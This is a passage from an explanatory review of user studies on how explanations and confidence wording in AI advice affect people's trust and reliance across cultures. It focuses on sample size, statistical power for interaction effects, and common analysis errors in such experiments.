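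A fair test would also have to keep the content of the explanations the same. The alternative sentence for Wiski removes the word "thinks", but it also adds evidence about other users. If Korean students preferred it, they might just like the extra information, and American students might prefer it too.

Other findings in Peters and Carman's review suggest predictions that are easier to test. East Asian participants tended to group objects by similarity and Western participants by rules, so explanations that show similar cases might suit East Asian users better, while explicit rules might suit Western users better. Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations than Americans did. An experiment could test either prediction by randomly assigning people from each culture to different types of explanation and giving them some right and some wrong advice.

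### The same AI in different countries

Said, Kang and Potinteu's *The Influence of Content and Explainability* came close to this design. The researchers showed 297 people in Germany and South Korea a chatbot based on GPT-4 and varied how much contextual information it gave. Korean participants trusted the chatbot more and reported better experiences with it. Country, topic and explanation also interacted, but the conference abstract does not give the direction or size of these interactions. The study measured trust and opinions rather than decisions. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, so a higher average rating does not necessarily mean that people would accept more advice.

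The 20-country survey of statistical literacy showed that larger comparisons are feasible. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) describes a survey of 1,100 people from ten countries, conducted in nine languages. Making a chatbot more humanlike affected trust differently in different countries, but the research was not about explanations. WUN (2026), a network of universities, has announced an experiment on whether explanations help people in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America trust a version of ChatGPT to the right degree.

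Some results from outside the West resemble Western ones. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, Maehigashi and Yamada gave people explanations in Japanese for suggested routes. Explanations raised both trust and acceptance, and their length (100 or 300 characters) made no significant difference. Written reasons also made Western participants more willing to accept advice in several of the experiments described earlier. But choosing a route was a matter of taste in the route study, so accepting a suggestion could not be right or wrong.

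Nationality is also a proxy for things other than culture, such as schooling, experience with chatbots and the quality of the AI in a person's language. Peters and Carman recommend measuring each person's nationality, ethnicity, home language and values, then testing which best predicts their responses. This is better than relying on nationality alone, but these characteristics overlap, so their effects are hard to separate.

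### Health workers in rural India

Research with people in poorer countries is particularly scarce. Peters and Carman cite a 2022 review that found only three papers on AI explanations involving communities in the Global South. Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh for *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*. All were women, with an average of 14 years' experience, and 28 had no more than a high-school education. Most had not heard of AI.

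The workers photographed a yellow baby doll with an app that appeared to diagnose jaundice, though the researchers had chosen its answers in advance. The app then showed two explanations that marked parts of the baby's body. The researchers had simplified both and translated them into Hindi. They had also removed the colour red because local staff said health messages used it to mean danger.

All the workers struggled with the explanations. They took the marked areas to be the parts of the baby that had jaundice, although they knew that jaundice affects the whole body. Some thought a row of images showed one baby getting sicker, when the images represented different possible diagnoses. If an explanation conflicted with what they knew, they tended to doubt themselves rather than the app. "A machine can never be wrong," one said. Several compared the app to a thermometer, which also gives a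 result without a reason.

Most of the health workers already trusted the app, and the explanations strengthened that trust. They still wanted explanations, partly to learn from them and partly to persuade parents to take a diagnosis seriously. Experiments that show an explanation to one person and score that person's answer don't measure this second use. Even if a health worker learns nothing from an explanation, it could help persuade parents to take a sick baby to a doctor, or to accept a wrong diagnosis.

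The researchers interviewed no comparison group, so the study cannot show how much of this was due to culture. American novices might misread the same images. The researchers also did not measure accuracy. Every diagnosis was some degree of jaundice, so the study could not show how often the workers would have rejected a false alarm.

*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) describes similar results from an earlier study by Okolo and others. In that study, health workers in India knew little about AI but were fairly open to it, and often treated its answers as infallible. Low AI literacy is as plausible an explanation for this trust as culture, and training could improve AI literacy.

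### Saying "I think" in Japanese and English

Comparing the same people in two languages removes many of these differences. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages: French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's…", and people chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves.

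People relied more on answers in Japanese than in English at every level of confidence the AI expressed, including doubt. One likely reason is that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so these phrases are a weaker sign of how sure a speaker is. French phrases had roughly the same effect as English ones, and strongly worded German answers were somewhat less persuasive.

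Rathi and colleagues then estimated the risk from strongly worded answers by multiplying how often people relied on them by how often such answers from GPT-4o were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded GPT-4o answers were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |

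The English column averages all three groups of bilinguals, so the table partly compares different people. This probably explains why French looks 12 points lower than English, even though the same people responded to both languages in roughly the same way.

The risk estimate also multiplies reliance rates from geography trivia by error rates from a multiple-choice exam, so it assumes that people would rely on wrong exam answers as often as they relied on the trivia answers. The estimate leaves out hedged answers, which made up 59% of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese and about 4% in English. A Japanese user would therefore see fewer strongly worded answers but might rely on more of the hedged ones.

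This is still the best evidence that the same confidence display can work differently for different users, because people made a choice and served as their own comparison. But the choice measured willingness to rely on the AI, and people saw too little of each answer to tell right from wrong. Ignoring a hedge also does little harm if the hedge carries little information. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and two Llama models were no more accurate when they did. Ignoring hedges from a well-calibrated system would do more harm. Designers who translate "probably" into another language should therefore test how often people follow the translated advice, as well as whether the words match.

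### Crowd workers, students and English speakers

Samples can be narrow in ways other than nationality. In Peters and Carman's review, 60 of the 206 papers used Amazon Mechanical Turk and 19 used Prolific. They cite research suggesting that about 80% of Mechanical Turk workers are in the United States, and recommend Prolific or LabintheWild, a site built to reach a wider range of people. Recruiting through another website would still miss people like the health workers in Uttar Pradesh, none of whom used a computer.

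Language requirements narrow samples further. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports an experiment that recruited adults on Prolific who were fluent in English. This is sensible when the explanations are in English, but it leaves out people who would have to read them in a weak second language. Peters and Carman's own review has a similar limit, because they searched only for papers in English and may have missed relevant work from China.

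Many of the experiments described earlier recruited students, including the medical students who chose drugs and the AI students who ranked robots. Students are similar in age and education, and those on the same course share much of the same knowledge. This similarity makes it easier to compare displays but harder to find out whether age, education or knowledge affects who benefits from them.

### How a narrow sample hides an effect

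Suppose a numeracy test runs from 0 to 10, and a confidence display changes a person's accuracy by

2 × (score − 4) percentage points.

The display lowers accuracy by 6 points for someone who scores 1, has no effect on someone who scores 4, and raises accuracy by 10 points for someone who scores 9. If the average score in the population is 5, the average gain is 2 points. Researchers who test only students with scores from 7 to 9, averaging 8, will find an average gain of 8 points and nobody harmed.

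Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Numeracy matters just as much among the students, but it produces a difference of only 4 points between the lowest and highest scorers, compared with 20 across the whole scale. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. Halving the spread of scores (their standard deviation) roughly doubles the uncertainty about how strongly the trait matters, so researchers need about four times as many people for the same precision.

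Correlations shrink as well. If a trait and an outcome have a correlation of *r* in the population, and the spread of the trait in the sample is *u* times as large, the expected correlation in the sample is

r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r at 0.30 and u at 0.5, the formula gives about 0.16. It assumes a straight-line relationship. For example, if a display harms only people who score below 4 and helps everyone else equally, a sample of students who all score above 7 will show no relationship between score and benefit, however many take part. A study in one country is the extreme case, because country does not vary and its effect cannot be estimated.

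Several earlier results may have this problem. The plant experiment had too few people who claimed to know plants well, and the study of comment moderators had too few with much experience of AI. Quality checks can also narrow a sample. Kopecka and colleagues accepted only Prolific workers with approval rates above 95% and included three attention checks. Such checks remove careless answers, but they also remove people low in need for cognition if people who dislike mental effort fail the checks more often.

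Recruiting only from the extremes creates the opposite problem. Comparing AI students with people who knew nothing about AI made any effect of AI knowledge easier to see, but those groups will differ more than two typical users would. To learn how much a trait matters in general, researchers should measure it first, then recruit people from across its whole range.

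## Statistical tests for differences between people

A sample can cover the whole range of a trait and still be far too small to show whether the trait matters, and few experiments on AI explanations have enough participants.

### How many people an interaction takes

Suppose N people take part in an experiment, and a random half of them see an explanation. Their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The *standard error* of an estimate is the typical size of its chance error, and for the average of n people it is σ/√n. Each half contains N/2 people. When researchers subtract one average from the other, the squares of the two errors add up, so the standard error of the average effect is

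√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

Now suppose that half the people in each group are numerate and half are not. The interaction between numeracy and the explanation combines four averages, each from only N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large.

*Power* is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant effect if the effect is real. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 to reach the usual threshold plus 0.84 so that 80% of estimates exceed it. Detecting an average effect of 0.4 standard deviations therefore takes (2.8 × 2 / 0.4)² = 196 people. Detecting an interaction half that size takes (2.8 × 4 / 0.2)² = 3,136 people. That is 16 times as many, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample, and the interaction's standard error is twice as large, which quadruples it again.

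This derivation comes from statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Gelman also calculates what happens if researchers test such an interaction with a sample chosen for the average effect. With 196 people, they would have about a 10% chance of detecting it. Statistically significant estimates would average about 0.69 standard deviations, more than three times the true 0.2. Of all estimates, significant or not, about one in four would be in the wrong direction.

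The factor of 16 depends on the pattern of effects, which the table gives in standard deviations.

| Effect on group A | Effect on group B | Interaction | People needed for the average effect | People needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 196 | 3,136 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 196 | 784 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 196 | 196 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 3,136 | 348 |

In the bottom row, the explanation harms one group and helps the other, as people often claim about beginners and experts. The average effect is close to zero, but a few hundred people are enough to detect the interaction. Experiments of that size can therefore provide evidence against large reversals, though they provide little evidence about modest differences.

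### The samples researchers use

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviews 121 user studies of explanations. The studies averaged 95 participants, with a range of 3 to 680, and 81 had fewer than 100. Some were interview studies with other aims, but even the largest sample would be too small to detect a modest interaction reliably.

| Sample | Smallest interaction with 80% power | Chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 |
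|---|---|---|
| 95 people (the average study) | 1.15 standard deviations | 7% |
| 196 people | 0.80 | 10% |
| 680 people (the largest study) | 0.43 | 26% |
| 3,136 people | 0.20 | 80% |

These figures assume two displays, and testing more displays leaves fewer participants for each. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) had 233 participants across four conditions after exclusions, just above the 230 required by its power calculation. That was reasonable for detecting a medium-sized average effect, but splitting each condition by a trait would leave about 29 people in each half. With groups that small, the study could detect an interaction between two conditions only if it was about one standard deviation or larger. *Engaging with AI* (2025) had 18 people in each of six conditions, because its power calculation assumed a very large effect (a correlation of 0.60). Splitting those groups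 would leave nine people in each half.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) shows more careful planning. The researchers ran a pilot with 57 people, used it to simulate experiments with up to 500, and found that 300 would give more than 80% power for both the average effects and the interaction. They recruited 304. But the interaction was between two things they could control, the AI's confidence and the amount of detail in its answer. A pilot of 57 people also gives only a rough estimate of the interaction's size, so the true power may have been lower.

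Most researchers don't explain their sample size. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) reviewed 220 papers and found no justification in 194. It accepted almost any reason, including a limited budget or the size of earlier studies. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Only 11 of the 220 papers were described as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the omission.

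Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples, but the justification may not be the cause, since careful or well-funded teams may do both. A sample size justified only for the average effect may still be too small to detect differences between people.

Psychologists have the same problem. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and estimated that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. *When Do Interaction/Moderation Effects Stabilize in Linear Regression?* simulated interactions between two traits measured on continuous scales. With 100 people or fewer, between 11% and 45% of the estimates had the wrong sign. In simulations of a realistic field study, estimates stabilized only at about 3,800 people. Experiments on AI displays should need somewhat fewer people,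 because researchers know exactly which display each person saw, whereas they measure traits with error.

### Common mistakes

A common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in only one of them. *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, also by Gelman, gives an example with two effects, estimated at 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the larger is significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The rough test of the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues gave a similar result. Researchers who checked 513 neuroscience articles in leading journals found 157 that needed to compare two effects, and about half of those made this mistake.

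Peters and Carman's own review contains an example. In their full set of quantitative papers, they found no significant link between broad conclusions and larger samples (p = 0.061). When they left out papers that had not been peer reviewed, the link became significant (p = 0.027). They reported this as a difference between the two analyses, although the correlations were almost the same (0.17 and 0.21).

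Median splits discard information, and *Methodological Considerations in the Recruitment and Analysis of Schizotypy Samples* points out that they can also hide a curved relationship. Suppose a confidence display raises accuracy by 6 points for people in the middle third of solo accuracy and does nothing for the top and bottom thirds, roughly as the belief-updating account predicts. Each half of the sample contains half of the middle third, so both halves gain 2 points on average, and a median split would make the benefit look unrelated to solo accuracy.

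Choosing the cut-off after looking at the data is worse than fixing it in advance. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, says that splitting at the median does not introduce bias, but warns against trying several cut-offs and keeping the one with the smallest p-value. A researcher who tries need for cognition scores of 3, 3.5 and 4 as cut-offs has three chances to find a difference that isn't there.

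The number of tests grows quickly when researchers measure several traits. With five traits, three displays and two outcomes, there are 30 possible interactions. If none of them is real and the tests are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Researchers can reduce this risk by requiring a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, but they would then need about twice as many people for the same power.

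Very easy or very hard tasks can also create differences between groups. Suppose dermatologists classify 19 of 20 easy moles correctly with or without an explanation, while novices improve from 12 to 15 with one. The explanation may seem to help only novices because the dermatologists had just one mistake left to correct. On harder moles, they might also have improved from 12 to 15. This is called a *ceiling effect*. A *floor effect* occurs when people get so few answers right that their scores can hardly fall, as with the physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin-disease study. Researchers can avoid both effects by piloting the cases and choosing ones on which no group scores near the top or bottom of the scale.

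Regression to the mean can make a useless display seem to help weak performers. Suppose everyone's true accuracy is 70%, and each person judges 20 moles without AI help. By luck, the lower-scoring half will average about 62% and the higher-scoring half about 78%. If everyone then judges 20 more moles with a display that has no effect, both halves will average about 70%, so the lower-scoring half will appear to gain 8 points and the higher-scoring half to lose 8.

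A randomly assigned control group solves this problem, because its weak half will also appear to improve. Another solution is to rank people on one set of cases and measure their gain on a different set. Moreau, Kirk and Waldie (2016), in *Seven Pervasive Statistical Flaws in Cognitive Training Interventions*, warn that regression to the mean also distorts studies that divide people into "responders" and "non-responders" after the fact. If an AI researcher counts how many doctors improved with an explanation, most of those improvements may be due to chance.

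### Which radiologists gained from AI?

A 2024 study of 140 radiologists avoided several of these mistakes. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that a chest X-ray showed each of 15 findings, such as fluid around the lungs. The study used 324 patient cases. Of the radiologists, 107 each read 30 cases with an AI's probability estimates and 30 different cases without them. The other 33 read the same 60 cases both ways, in sessions at least two weeks apart.

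The researchers compared each estimate with the average estimate of five experienced chest specialists. A radiologist who answered 60 when the specialists averaged 95 had an error of 35 points. They measured the benefit of AI as how much it reduced a radiologist's average error.

This benefit varied considerably between radiologists. Across all findings, the AI increased one radiologist's average error by 1.3 points and reduced another's by 1.4. These changes are sizable relative to radiologists' average errors without AI, which ranged from about 6 to 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the AI's effect ranged from an 8.9-point increase in error to a 5.6-point reduction.

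The researchers then tried to predict who would benefit, using years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. They had this information for 136 radiologists. They built a model from half of them and used it to make predictions for the other half, then swapped the halves.

| Group | Average reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Radiologists the model expected to gain more | 0.07 points |
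| Radiologists the model expected to gain less | 0.09 points |
| Radiologists who actually gained more than the median | 0.47 points |
| Radiologists who actually gained no more than the median | −0.36 points |

The model was no better than guessing, and none of the three characteristics predicted the overall benefit by itself. This counts against giving AI only to junior staff on the assumption that they will benefit most. But the published intervals for the model's two groups suggest that the true difference between them could be as large as about 0.4 points in either direction, around half the 0.83-point difference a perfect predictor would have found. The researchers also split experience at its median of six years, so they may have missed a weak or curved relationship.

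Skill without AI did not reliably predict benefit either. When the researchers measured unaided error and benefit on the same cases, each extra point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points more benefit, a highly significant result. When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant. Regression to the mean had produced much of the apparent link.

The AI's accuracy mattered far more. The AI reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points when its probability was within 20 points of the specialists' average, but increased their error by 16.8 points when its probability was more than 80 points off, which happened in only 371 estimates.

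The gain formula predicts that less accurate people will benefit more from deferring to an AI, but skill predicted little in this study. One possible reason is range restriction, because all the participants were practising radiologists. The study compared AI probabilities with no AI and included no explanations, so it shows how hard it is to predict who benefits from AI advice, but it did not test who benefits from adding an explanation or a confidence figure to that advice.

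### The choice of cases

The cases people see can matter more than what they know about the system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Everyone saw the same kind of display, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heatmap. The study randomly assigned each person one of five sets of cases and one of five introductions, which differed in what they revealed about the AI's limitations.

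Ventura and colleagues then measured how far people's trust in each prediction and their estimates of its accuracy were from the AI's actual performance. The set of cases explained 31% to 33% of the variation in this distance, while the introduction explained only about 3%. They conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than the information they received beforehand.

Some of this large difference comes from how the researchers measured it. If everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100, people whose AI was right on 10 of 15 cases (67%) would be 3 points away from its accuracy, and people whose AI was right on 13 (87%) would be 17 points away. The set of cases would explain all of the variation in distance, even though it had no effect on anyone's trust. In the original trust and accuracy ratings, the set of cases explained 6% to 7% of the variation and the introduction about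 5%, so the two mattered almost equally. The study also measured trust rather than decisions and did not vary the display.

The warning is still useful because many experiments show everyone the same dozen cases. In the skin lesion experiment that compared four confidence formats, for example, a single photograph accounted for half of the opportunities to abandon a right answer. Adding participants cannot fix this. If an interaction varies between cases with a standard deviation of 20 points, 12 cases leave a standard error of 20/√12, or about 6 points, even with a million participants. With 48 cases, the error falls to about 3 points. Researchers don't have to show everyone all 48, because they can give each person a random selection from a larger pool, as the radiologist study did.

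### Better designs

Showing each person more cases also reduces the number of people needed. Suppose people average 70% correct, their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points within each group, and researchers want 80% power to detect a 5-point interaction between two equal groups.

| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| 12 cases each, one display per person | 1,380 |
| 48 cases each, one display per person | 720 |
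| 48 cases each, 24 with each of two displays | 220 |

The last design needs far fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, which removes differences in general skill. The figures assume that a display affects everyone in a group equally and works equally well on every case, so a real experiment would need more people. Using one display may also change how people respond to the next, so researchers should randomise the order and check whether it matters. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* found in simulations that such designs, which vary one factor within each person and another between people, increased power by 75%.

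Researchers should analyse traits on their full scale instead of splitting them into upper and lower halves. In the earlier example, detecting a 0.2 difference between the halves took 3,136 people. If the trait follows a bell curve and the effect changes steadily as the trait increases, using the full scale reduces this to about 2,000. Researchers can also add a curved term to the model to check whether people in the middle of the scale gain most.

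An unreliable questionnaire can cancel this saving. A measure as noisy as the four-item numeracy test, which has an internal consistency of 0.59, would raise the required sample from 2,000 people to about 3,400. Adding ten questions may therefore be a much cheaper way to gain power than recruiting another thousand participants.

*Multilevel models* can account for differences between people and between cases at the same time. They also allow *shrinkage*, which pulls each person's estimated gain towards the average, and pulls noisy estimates further. The estimate is

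average gain + [t² / (t² + s²)] × (person's observed gain − average gain),

where t is the standard deviation of people's true gains and s is the standard error of this person's observed gain. Suppose the average gain is 2 points, t is 4 and s is 8. A doctor who appears to gain 12 points gets a weight of 16/80, or 0.2, and an estimated gain of only 4 points. Without shrinkage, the spread of gains across doctors would look more than twice as large as it is. The radiologist study used shrinkage when it measured how much individuals differed.

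Preregistration means publishing the planned analysis before collecting data. It helps only if the plan covers the interaction, including the trait, how researchers will measure it, the outcome and the expected direction. In his original 2018 post on the factor of 16, Gelman criticises the common practice of designing and even preregistering a study for its average effect, then searching for interactions. This is especially risky when researchers do it because the average effect was disappointing.

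Preregistering a precise prediction can also increase power. In the same simulations of 2×2 designs, a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, increased power by 21%. A test for a specific pattern, in which a treatment works in one group and has no effect in the other, increased power by 62%. But these tests suit only researchers with a firm prediction. For novices, the deference and verification accounts predict opposite results, and a one-sided test could detect only one of them.

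Few teams can recruit 3,000 people, but several teams can combine their data. Sixteen experiments with 196 people each would give 3,136 participants. If the experiments were analysed separately, only one or two would be likely to detect an interaction of 0.2, and those would overestimate it. The combined data would give about 80% power if the effect was similar in all sixteen. The teams would need to share each participant's data and use the same trait measures. They should also estimate the interaction within each experiment before combining the results, because experiments with more numerate participants may also have used easier tasks or better AI systems.

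Researchers who find no significant interaction should report an interval for its size. If a difference of 5 points would change which display a hospital uses, a non-significant result with an interval from −3 to 4 points is good evidence that the hospital can ignore the trait, while one with an interval from −8 to 12 points is inconclusive. Nimmo and colleagues found mostly null results, but they planned their sample to detect a standardised effect of 0.2 and could easily have missed much weaker ones.
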